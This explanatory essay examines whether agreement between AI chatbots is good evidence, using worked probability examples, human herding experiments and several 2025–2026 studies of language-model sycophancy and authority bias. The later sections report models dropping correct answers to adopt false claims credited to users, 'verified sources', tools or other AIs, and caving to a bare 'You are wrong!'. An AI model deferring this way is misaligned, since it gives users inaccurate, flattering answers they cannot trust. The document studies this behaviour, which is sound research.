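Agreement between models is still evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* had several models write programs for the same tasks and counted programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs. The programs passed held-out tests 95.2% of the time when the whole panel agreed, compared with 52.9% when it split. That gap depends on the models having answered without seeing each other's work.

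### Why the systems still disagree so often

Systems that share many errors can also often disagree. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models with accuracy above 60% on two hard question sets and found that pairs of models gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions.

The fact-checking company Lenz found more disagreement on claims its users submitted. Jordanov (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave 1,000 of them to five systems: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The systems disagreed on 672 claims. At least one system differed from the majority on 540 of these, and there was no majority on the other 132. On 211 claims, one system answered "True" and another "False".

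The prompt probably inflated these numbers, because it required the systems to choose one of four undefined labels without explaining their choice. Three of the five systems also couldn't search the web. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) repeated the test in August under the same title, with newer models, fresh claims, web search for all five, five defined labels and a few sentences of reasoning before each verdict. The systems still split on 632 of 997 claims, but the share of claims that one system labelled "True" and another "False" fell from 21% to 3%. Most of the remaining splits were between neighbouring labels such as "True" and "Mostly True". Because so much changed at once, it's impossible to tell which change made the difference.

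A user with two chatbots would also see disagreement less often than a panel of five shows it. In the August test, all five systems agreed on only 37% of claims, the rate expected if each independently gave the consensus verdict 82% of the time. Any two of the systems gave the same label on 49% to 76% of claims, depending on the pair. The systems rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, so a user can infer little from a confident reply about whether another system would disagree.

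Neither version had human-checked answers, so the tests can't show how often the unanimous verdicts were wrong, and Jordanov warns against treating a majority of models as the truth. The tests do suggest that a second model could often contradict the first if it hasn't seen the first one's answer.

### The same second opinion, blind and shown

An invented example shows roughly how much of that room disappears when the second system sees the first answer. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time and err independently, but when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm.

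With a blind second opinion, both AIs are right on 640 of 1,000 questions (0.8 × 0.8). Both are wrong on 40, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those. They therefore agree on 664 questions, and the agreed answer is right on 640 of them, or 96%.

Now suppose the user relays the first answer to a second system with a resistance of 0.7 and a receptivity of 0.9. If the second system would have been right on its own, assume it stays right when shown a correct answer and adopts a wrong one whenever it fails to resist. If it would have been wrong on its own, assume it endorses any wrong answer it is shown.

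| Out of 1,000 questions | Blind second opinion | Second system shown the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, and both are right | 640 | 784 |
| Agree, and both are wrong | 24 | 88 |
| Disagree, and the first was right | 160 | 16 |
| Disagree, and the first was wrong | 176 | 112 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 96% | 90% |
| Chance that the first was wrong if they disagree | 52% | 88% |
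| Accuracy of the second system | 80% | 90% |

False confirmations rise from 24 to 88. In 48 of the 64 additional cases, the second system would otherwise have answered correctly. In the other 16, it would have given a different wrong answer, and the disagreement would at least have alerted the user.

Relaying the first answer also has advantages. It raises the second system's own accuracy from 80% to 90%, and it makes an objection much stronger evidence of an error. The first answer is usually wrong when the second system objects after seeing it, compared with about half the time when the second system disagrees without having seen it.

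The better method depends on what she does next. If she looks up every disputed answer in a reliable source, the blind method takes 336 searches and leaves 24 errors, while the relay takes 128 and leaves 88. If she never looks anything up and takes the second system's answer, the relay leaves her with 104 errors instead of 200. It would be a mistake to relay the claim and then treat agreement as if it were blind, because an agreed answer is nearly three times as likely to be wrong as she thinks.

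Assuming that the two systems' errors are independent overstates how much their agreement is worth. With a correlation of 0.4, close to several of the measured values, both systems are wrong on 104 questions instead of 40. When they agree, they are then right 92% of the time if the second system hasn't seen the first's answer and 86% if it has, not far above the 80% she could expect from the first system alone.

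### When seeing the first answer helps

The relay improved the second system's accuracy in the example, but it won't always. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracies of the first and second systems, with independent errors. The second system can gain only where the first is right and it would have been wrong, which happens with probability *a*₁(1 − *a*₂). It can lose only where the first is wrong and it would have been right, which has probability (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂. It gains on a share of the first group equal to its receptivity, and loses on the share of the second that it fails to resist. So the relay helps when

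*a*₁(1 − *a*₂) × receptivity > (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂ × (1 − resistance)

In the example, the left side is 0.144 and the right side is 0.048, which takes the second system from 0.800 to 0.896.

Suppose a user relays answers from a weak system, right half the time, to a strong one that is right 90% of the time, with the same resistance and receptivity. The gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135, so the second system's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. An answer that both systems support is right only 73% of the time, so the user would have done better to ask the second system alone.

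Dividing both sides makes the condition easier to use:

[*a*₁/(1 − *a*₁)] / [*a*₂/(1 − *a*₂)] > (1 − resistance) / receptivity

The left side is the ratio of the first system's odds of being right to the second's. With a resistance of 0.7 and a receptivity of 0.9, the right side is one third, so the first system's odds must be at least a third of the second's. If the second system is right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), the first needs odds of 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy, to do no harm. If the first system is right only half the time, the second would need a resistance above 0.9.

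Correlated errors make this condition stricter when the first system is the weaker one. They remove the same number of questions from the group where the second system can gain and the group where it can lose, and the first group is smaller. At the break-even point just described, with accuracies of 75% and 90%, a correlation of 0.4 shrinks the group of possible gains from 75 questions per 1,000 to 23, and the group of possible losses from 225 to 173. With the relay, the second system then gives about 31 fewer correct answers per 1,000 than it would without it.

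A first system that is accurate overall can still be unreliable on the answers a user relays. If she relays only the answers that look odd to her, a system that is right 80% of the time overall may be right on only half of those. The questions may be harder for the second system too, which would make it less accurate than usual.

### When the rates change with the question

All these calculations assume the same accuracy and the same resistance for every question. Real systems do better on some questions than others, and a system may also abandon an answer more easily when it is less confident in it.

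Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Both systems are right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, so their average accuracy is still 80%. The second system's resistance is 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, and its receptivity is 0.9 on both. After a relay, agreement on an easy question is right 99% of the time. On a hard question, it is right 73% of the time, compared with 85% for blind agreement.

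This also means that a measured resistance can be too high. Experiments usually plant a wrong claim on every question the model can answer, easy or hard, which here would give a resistance of 0.74. But a real first system makes most of its mistakes on the hard questions, and the second system's resistance across all the first system's mistakes is only 0.57.

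## Experiments on how people copy one another and take advice from AI

The value of a second AI's agreement also depends on how the user interprets it. She has to decide how much weight to give an outside answer against her own view, and notice when two answers rest on the same evidence. Economists and sociologists have tested people on both, mostly in experiments that used coloured balls or pop songs.

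### The queue in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) had real people make decisions one after another, as in the herding models. A die throw chose one of two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. Six people in turn each saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and announced which urn they thought it was. They heard all the earlier announcements but saw only their own ball, and they earned money for a correct guess.

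A single ball points to the right urn two times in three, so a cascade should start once one urn leads by two announcements. The draws made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. If anyone who finds the two urns equally likely announces the one her own ball points to, a fifth of such cascades should, in theory, settle on the wrong urn.

So cascades do form among real people, but less reliably than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind and found that people followed their own ball in most of the situations where copying others would have paid better. On average, people went against their own ball only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

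That estimate was probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out in a comment with the same title, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the balls from the draws that happened to come up. In a few cases, those estimates implied that the first person in the queue should bet against her own ball. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead used the true proportions, on 30,683 decisions that overlapped with Weizsäcker's data by about 95%. They found that people copied 60% of the time, rather than 44%, when copying was the better choice, and followed their own ball 92% of the time when that was better. Half of the people abandoned their own ball when the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1.

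People are therefore modestly biased towards their own evidence. This bias also costs them little. In the situations where they should have copied, they still earned 87% of what they could have, which means that many of their mistakes came when copying would have paid only slightly more.

Carol, the third person in the queue described earlier, has one of those close decisions. Despite her own unfavourable signal, she should think the claim 57% likely to be true. That is below 61%, so if the pooled figure applies to her, she is more likely to reject the claim than accept it. Rejecting it would make her slightly less accurate, but would let the fourth person learn from her choice.

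### When a popular mistake fades

If many people stick with their own judgment, a wrong majority should shrink. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, sets out the condition. Suppose a share *x* of earlier people chose the worse of two options. That option can hold its lead only if the next people choose it at least as often, that is, if

P(next person chooses the worse option) ≥ *x*

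Suppose 15% of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but 95% of the first group happened to choose it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own preference and the crowd's, 55% choose it. If that group is as large as the first, the overall share falls to 75%, and 45% of the following group choose the worse option. The overall share keeps falling toward 15% as long as people give the crowd any fixed weight below 100%, though more weight on the crowd slows the fall.

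Van de Rijt checked the condition against older experiments. In the best known, from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors had confidently given the wrong answer. In another, people rated a wine that had been spoiled with vinegar after seeing fake favourable ratings. A third repeated the urn task with queues of 20 or 40 people.

| Task | Earlier answers for the worse option | Next people who chose it |
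|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, all actors wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Matching lines, one person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Wine with vinegar | 88% | 17% |
| Urns, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Urns, small wrong majority | 64% | 57% |

The second column is always higher than the third, so all of these errors were disappearing. But the gap is wide where people could see or taste the answer for themselves, and narrow for the urns, where each person had one weak clue. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is more like the participants in the urn experiments than those who judged lines.

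The best-known test of popularity over a longer run is the Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. They were split at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. All the counts started at zero, so any difference between the worlds came from chance and its later effects. The songs were arranged at random in the first experiment and ordered by popularity in the second.

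Visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular in every world, and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. Both effects were stronger when the most popular songs were at the top of the list. The songs people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and their least favorites rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Downloads moved closer to people's independent choices over time, although people often cite these experiments as evidence that early luck decides what becomes popular. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the choices of the group that saw no counts. The later half matched those choices better in 15 of the 16 worlds. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, report that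 the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. A perfect match was not possible because a limited number of downloads is a noisy measure of taste. Van de Rijt estimated that people choosing alone would have reached about 0.79 and 0.75 in the later halves, so the first experiment had almost fully corrected by the time it ended, while the second had further to go. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues found much less consistent correction when AI agents replaced the people.

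Popularity counts may have helped with the correction. The earliest participants had no idea which of the 48 unknown songs to try, so many of them missed the best ones. Later participants could start with songs that others had liked, but they still judged those songs for themselves.

Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a harsher test in *Leading the Herd Astray*. Partway through the experiment, they secretly inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. This is compatible with self-correction, because a false lead can shrink even while it wins a song more downloads than it deserves. Van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the weaker one, and in all of them the better song was regaining ground when the experiment ended.

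To test whether such a recovery would eventually be complete, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, ranging from wallpaper designs to a visual puzzle. Among people who chose without seeing any counts, 31% to 41% picked the less favoured option. The others saw a counter that started by falsely giving that option about 93% of the votes and then updated with each new choice. Roughly half of the first hundred people chose it, but its lead then shrank and, in all seven cases, disappeared. Over the whole run, 34% to 43% of those who saw the counter chose the less favoured option, hardly more than among people who saw no counts.

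One variant turned out differently. About 550 people saw only the options that two randomly picked earlier participants had chosen. If those two had chosen the same thing, the new participant got no choice, and the computer entered that option for her. Let *x* be the current share of the worse option, and *q* the chance that someone who sees both options picks it. The next person's choice is then the worse option with probability

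*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*q*

This is larger than *x* whenever *q* is above one half. In two of the seven questions, a slight majority of those who could choose (54% and 55%) picked the option with the false lead, and that option came to dominate. If both options had always been visible, that majority would have been too small to sustain a 93% lead.

This variant forced people to copy, which no chatbot does, but a chatbot usually gives one answer rather than a list of competing answers with vote counts. A user who gets a wrong name from the first system and relays it may never see the right one unless the second system gives it.

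In all these experiments, the "better" option is the one that most people choose when they can't see anyone else's choice. That is a reasonable standard for songs, but the most popular answer to a factual question can be wrong. A group whose members share a misconception will correct itself back towards it, as would two AI systems with correlated errors.

### Counting the same report more than once

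In the urn experiments, each person draws a new ball, so a long queue always contains plenty of evidence, even if people's choices hide it. Relayed claims often add no new evidence. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people notice when the reports they receive overlap.

Participants estimated a hidden number. Four computers each produced an independent, imprecise reading of it. One group saw all four readings. The other group saw the first computer's reading and three reports, each of which averaged that reading with one of the others. This group knew how the reports were made, so they could recover the other three readings with simple arithmetic and had the same information as the first group.

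Suppose the four readings are 40, 100, 100 and 100 (invented numbers). The first group should answer 85, the average. The second group sees 40, 70, 70 and 70. Doubling each 70 and subtracting 40 recovers the three readings of 100, so the right answer is again 85. But someone who simply averages the numbers she sees gets 62.5, because the first computer's reading is part of all four numbers and gets five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

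Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it and averages the reports). The median score was 0.68 in the group that saw overlapping reports and 0.05 in the group that saw separate readings, with 47 people in each group. In the invented example, a score of 0.68 means an estimate of about 70, two thirds of the way from the correct answer to the naive one.

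Roughly doubling what participants earned hardly helped, with medians of 0.65 and 0.02. Simplifying the task brought the median for overlapping reports down to 0.00. Scores varied widely between people, even in the simpler version, so a median of zero doesn't mean that everyone got it right. Most participants had the mathematical skills they needed. According to Enke and Zimmermann, they approached the problem in the wrong way, and drawing their attention to the separate readings behind the reports changed their estimates a lot.

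This is close to what happens in a relay. The first computer corresponds to the first AI system, and an averaged report corresponds to the answer a second system would give if it moved halfway from its blind answer, given without seeing the claim, to the claim it was shown. A user has one advantage over Enke and Zimmermann's participants: she relayed the claim herself, so she doesn't need to be told that the second answer may contain the first. But she can't subtract the first system's influence without a blind answer to show how far the second system moved.

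### What people make of several AI answers

If people treat matching AI answers as separate evidence, showing them more answers should make them more confident. Two small studies give some idea of how people react, though neither had people relay answers to one another.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions to think about. Each person saw a single answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The researchers hoped that seeing the variation would make people less trusting. Questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the AI seemed showed no statistically significant differences, but with 19 people spread over four questions, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

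The interviews are more informative. Some participants took the similarity of the ten answers about who invented the lightbulb as a sign that they were accurate. One liked having "a little bit more confirmation", and another thought the overlap made the model seem reliable. But Ding's test of GPT-4.1 showed that agreement among ten answers from one model is about the weakest kind there is. Differing answers didn't reliably make people suspicious, and one participant thought they showed how much the model knew.

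Another question, a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother, shows how counting answers can go wrong. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so the answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers in one set began by naming Keira, whose brother must be younger than she is, so a reader who went by the majority would have been wrong. Two of those eight went on to argue for Clarissa, which gave anyone following the reasoning a good chance of noticing the mistake. Several participants pointed out that the answers differed.

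The second study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* by Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), gave 22 people a browser extension for checking statistics in a news article. They could run an automatic AI check, chat with an AI, view a table of the underlying data and build charts. Some participants began with the AI and confirmed its verdict by hand, some checked by hand first and then used the AI, and some used both side by side. They trusted the AI more when several tools pointed to the same conclusion and less when its outputs were inconsistent.

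Trusting tools more when they agree is sensible if the tools are different enough. A chart drawn from the data can contradict a wrong AI verdict independently of the AI, and participants relied mainly on charts to audit what it had told them. The AI chat is a weaker check on the automatic AI verdict because the two may share mistakes. The growth in trust when tools agreed doesn't show whether people distinguished between these two kinds of check. Neither study shows whether agreement between AI answers made people's final judgments more accurate, which would require comparing the same people's answers with and without the extra AI opinion.

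Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how interacting with AI changed people's judgments in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad overall. They showed a slight bias, choosing "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an AI on those judgments, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's judgments began to lean towards "sad" too. Their bias grew more than it did when people saw other people's judgments, partly because the AI had exaggerated the bias and partly because people changed their minds more readily in response to an AI. Many participants didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

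The AI in this experiment exaggerated a slight bias in the answers it was trained on, but ordinary relays don't retrain the AI. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a chatbot that receives a slightly wrong claim to return a more extreme version. The last step of the experiment applies better to relays, because people adopted an AI's error, and did so more readily than another person's. This is the opposite of the stubbornness in the urn experiments.

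### Too little copying or too much

Weizsäcker's participants relied too little on other people, whereas Enke and Zimmermann's gave too much weight to a repeated report. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differed. People in the urn experiments had their own evidence and had to decide when to disregard it, while those in the estimation task had none and only had to combine what others reported.

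Someone can give advice too little weight and also mistake repeated advice for independent opinions. Suppose a user gives each outside opinion half the weight of her own and counts each one separately. If one AI contradicts her, she won't change her mind. A second that agrees with the first will leave her undecided, and a third will convince her, even if the second and third only repeated what she relayed from the first. Underweighting advice therefore protects her from the first AI's error only until she has relayed it a few times.

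Which mistake matters more in a relay depends on what the user knew beforehand. The user in the opening example thought Mamdani was the mayor, so she had a private signal, and the urn experiments suggest that she would be slow to give it up when one chatbot contradicted her. Many people ask a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer, so everything they know about the question comes from the AI systems they consult. Their situation is closer to that of participants in the estimation task. Glickman and Sharot's results also suggest that people yield more to an AI than to the human strangers in an urn experiment.

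The self-correction in the Music Lab is less reliable when a user relays claims between chatbots. It came from a steady supply of new people who could each listen to a song and decide whether they liked it. A user with two chatbots adds only her own judgment, and she can't tell whether a date or a drug dose is right just by reading it. She can look it up, but a second AI's agreement often persuades people that they don't need to.

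Most people may be able to handle a single relay. Enke and Zimmermann's median participant made no error in the easier version of the task, and a user who has just pasted one answer into another chat window can hardly have forgotten doing so. Keeping track of where each claim came from is harder when she has asked three systems, told each of them some of what the others said, and returned the next day to a conclusion they all seem to support.

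## Experiments on whose claims a model believes

The second system also has to decide how much weight to give a relayed claim, with only the user's word for where it came from. To test how much the stated source matters, researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a sentence backing a particular wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to it. Then they change only who supposedly made the claim. If "a professor says it's B" changes more answers than "I think it's B", the extra changes come from the label, since neither sentence offers any other reason to pick B.

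### Users, experts and lookup tools

Shapira and colleagues published the most thorough version of this test in October 2026. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options. To make the false claims believable, they used the wrong option that an older model, Llama 3.3, scored as most plausible.

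Claims from every kind of source changed some answers. Claims from a professor, a textbook or several agreeing sources changed far more answers than the user's own "I believe the answer is". The user was more persuasive than a neutral third party, such as a friend the user had asked. The pattern also held when the claim came as a challenge after the model had already answered. But the effect on a given question often differed between the two settings, with a correlation of only 0.49.

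The models also followed an independent source's wrong answers more often as the accuracy stated for it in the prompt rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose a model is 95% sure of the right answer and gives a 2% chance to one of the nine wrong options, and a source that is right 90% of the time names that option. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the option's probability from 2% to 62%, and the model should switch. But if the source picks that option in 60% of its mistakes because it is tempting, the probability rises only to 23%, and the model should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues deliberately chose tempting options, so their test is closer to the second case, as is a relay between two systems with correlated errors.

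Two of the comparisons are especially close to a relay. In the first, either the model called a lookup tool that returned a wrong answer, or the user only reported that a tool had returned it. The user's report changed most models' answers nearly as often as the real tool result did. In the second, the user and a more credible source each backed a different wrong option, as in "A university professor says the answer is C. I believe the answer is F." When the models changed their answers, they chose the source's option more often than the user's, often by a large margin.

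To test whether models agree with a user's false claim only to please that user, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on correctness. The false claim changed answers by a similar amount either way. The models had understood the instructions, since they could say who would receive the answer, and the researchers checked that they could use this information in a points game where the best move depended on it. So the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience. They may still have learned to defer because people rewarded agreement during training, since a habit learned that way can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

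Shapira and colleagues then compared how often each model adopted a claim from the user and the same claim from a credible source. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the claims from users and 27% of those from credible sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

In this comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and on those the claim was correct. Each figure therefore averages the rates at which a model accepted false claims and correct ones, so 21% is not the share of false claims that Opus 5 accepted. An average of 98% is only possible if both rates are at least 96%, and the same arithmetic limits the rates behind the other averages.

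| Model | Who makes the claim | Average adoption | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | User | 21% | At least 58% | At most 42% |
| Opus 5 | Credible source | 27% | At least 46% | At most 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | User | 78% | At most 44% | At least 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | Credible source | 98% | At most 4% | At least 96% |

Sonnet 5 hardly judged the credible sources' claims at all. By the break-even rule given earlier, showing a claim to a system with these rates improves its answers only if the source is at least about as accurate as the system. Opus 5 is harder to assess because the averages don't show whether it rejected mostly false claims, which would make it a good second opinion, or rejected claims regardless of whether they were true.

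### "My calculator showed"

Kawada and Kellis tested the wording more directly, using arithmetic problems and nine downloadable models. In every model, a wrong number was more persuasive after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. Hedged reports fell between the two in eight of the nine models. Both messages came from the user, and neither contained evidence that a calculator existed.

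A wrong number presented as a tool result was even more persuasive, again in all nine models. Whether the tool was called a calculator, Python or a maths evaluator made little difference. Tool results also made the models rely less on their own prior views. If a model's odds on the suggested number, compared with the right one, were ten times higher on one problem than on another before it saw any suggestion, a reasoner using Bayes' rule would keep that tenfold difference afterwards. In these models, it shrank to between two and seven times when the suggestion came from a user, and to between one and three times when it came from a tool.

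The models accepted a wrong number much more often when it was a mistake they tended to make themselves. For each problem, Kawada and Kellis found the mistake the model made most often when working alone, then compared it with other wrong numbers about equally far from the truth. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the comparison numbers 6% of the time. Two large Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time and the comparison numbers about 65% of the time.

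On most of these problems, the model already favoured its usual mistake over the truth and would often have given that answer without being shown it, so much of this isn't deference. But it does show which relayed errors a model is most likely to accept. If the first system makes the same kinds of mistakes as the second, its errors will tend to be the ones the second finds most plausible. A model that rejects random wrong numbers in a test could therefore still accept many of the errors that users bring it from a similar chatbot.

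Models can also fail to apply a check that they are able to do. Kawada and Kellis ran separate trials in which models judged a claim or used it. The failure was clearest in puzzles that asked a model to assign "true" or "false" to several variables so that a list of conditions held. When each of the twelve models had to solve a puzzle with an invalid proposal in view, it gave the proposal as its answer in 93% to 100% of the cases where it had rejected that proposal when asked to judge it.

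The wording of a relay can make the same difference. A user who writes "Grok says Mamdani isn't the mayor. Is that right?" is asking the model to check the claim, while one who writes "If Mamdani isn't the mayor, who is?" is asking for an answer that takes the claim as given. The gap may be a different size in the best current chatbots, because they are much stronger than the models in this study, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. But the result suggests that a user who wants to know whether a claim is true should ask that directly rather than build the claim into another question.

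A wrong suggestion can occasionally help. Seeing a near miss raised the models' success rate from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved unaided, but cut it from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved unaided. A relayed error is therefore most damaging when the second system would have solved the problem on its own.

### Verified sources and self-declared experts

*Authority Bias in Language Models*, a study by Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra published in September 2026, used open-ended trivia questions instead of multiple choice. Its test sentence credited a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, that sentence overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed neither the source nor the user.

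A user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer was less persuasive to most of the models, although the two were about equally persuasive to OLMo-2. In all five downloadable models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the verified source changed the most. Two intermediate wordings didn't always rank in the expected order, so small differences in how authoritative a sentence sounds may not matter much.

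The difference in phrasing between the two main prompts could explain part of the gap. To control for this, Kumar and Chopra gave three models a prompt that named the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim word for word. A gap of 20 to 50 percentage points remained. They then altered the models' internal activity to make the source look more like a user, without changing the text, and the gap shrank by 55% to 61%. So these models represent who made a claim, and that representation affects whether they follow it.

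This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues, who argue that deference to users is part of a general tendency to update on what the prompt contains. In each of two small models, they found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then also followed experts, reference works and tools less, even though the researchers had chosen the weights using only examples with users. Kumar and Chopra, by contrast, partly separated deference to users from deference to sources in three models. Removing the internal pattern for a source's claims reduced deference to sources more, and removing the pattern for a user's claims reduced deference to users more. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source pattern also cut deference to users by 37 percentage points, compared with 64 for sources.

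The two results fit together if part of the mechanism is shared and part is specific to the speaker. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again using only claims from external sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. Kumar and Chopra likewise found that the internal patterns for the two kinds of claim were nearly identical, but that the small difference had a large effect. A chatbot that has become better at resisting its users' opinions may therefore still accept a false claim that a user attributes to a source.

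### Claims from another AI

None of the labels so far was "another AI", the most natural one for a relay. In the closest test, Bajaj and Tiganj (*Who Do LLMs Trust?*, 2026) gave Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions with sentences such as "I also asked an LLM and it answered YES".

On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when nine experts all backed that same answer, and 16% of the time when nine LLMs did. Friends had about the same influence as LLMs. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong with no suggestion, so the nine LLMs added only about five percentage points of error, and the nine experts about 25.

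Counting only changed answers can miss a loss of confidence. For Llama 3.3, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the probability of each answer. Nine LLMs supporting the wrong answer typically multiplied its odds by about 40, compared with 10 for friends and nearly 3,000 for experts. A model that starts out very sure can keep its answer despite a 40-fold increase, but it may then have little confidence left if the user raises another objection.

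In a second experiment, one person and one LLM gave opposite answers. When the person was a domain expert, 81% to 95% of the models' changes of answer were towards the expert, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, 60% to 72% were towards the LLM. The questions had only two answers, so in those cases the model switched to the LLM's answer even though the friend had supported its original one. But with a friend involved, the models changed their answers on only 4% of the factual questions.

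Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, compared how models respond to positions attributed to another AI, to the user and to the model itself. They used 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether breaking a promise is acceptable if it prevents serious harm. Each model first placed its own view on a seven-point scale. The researchers then presented the dilemma again with a note that the model, the user or another AI had previously chosen a different position. They counted the model as adopting that position if it now gave the position a higher probability than its original choice.

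| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

Another AI was less persuasive than the user for seven of the eight models, but the gap was only three to five points for the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. These dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model that changes its position hasn't made a mistake and has no fact to check the new position against. People would probably also give way more easily on a close moral question than on the name of a mayor. When Wang and Koch tried another of their experiments on 17 factual questions, the pattern they had found for moral questions mostly didn't appear.

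The first column matters when a claim returns to the system that made it, or when a user wrongly tells a chatbot "you said this earlier". In a smaller test on 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted position 81% of the time after "Note that your previous answer was", and 11% of the time when the note mentioned only "an earlier response". The results in the first column may also explain why it's risky to put another AI's words in the assistant role, which presents them as the model's own.

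After the models had adopted new positions, Wang and Koch gave each one an argument for its original view. Seven of the eight models kept 26% to 47% of the positions they had adopted, and GPT-4o kept about the same share under all three source labels. A source label may therefore affect whether a model adopts a relayed claim without affecting how hard it is to argue the model out of it.

A chatbot's stated trust in other AIs may not predict its behavior. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) had eight models rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on a 100-point scale, for tasks from flying a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" lowered its rating further.

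The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. In half the trials, the human was right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%. In the other half, the rates were reversed. Most of the models favoured the algorithm, often even when its record was clearly worse, although the models' earlier answers had expressed more trust in humans.

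Those results came from 2024 models. When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the average difference in trust had almost disappeared, and the models were much better at betting on whichever predictor had the better record. Both biases shrank within about 18 months, so the results for Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4o may have become outdated just as quickly.

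### When the user says only that the answer is wrong

Sometimes a user relays another AI's disagreement but not its answer, as in "Another AI says you're wrong". *Certainty robustness* (2026) provides a baseline for this case because it tested the statement "You are wrong!" with no source or alternative answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers (71%), GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133 (23%), and Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of 169 (8%). Each model also corrected 11 of its wrong answers.

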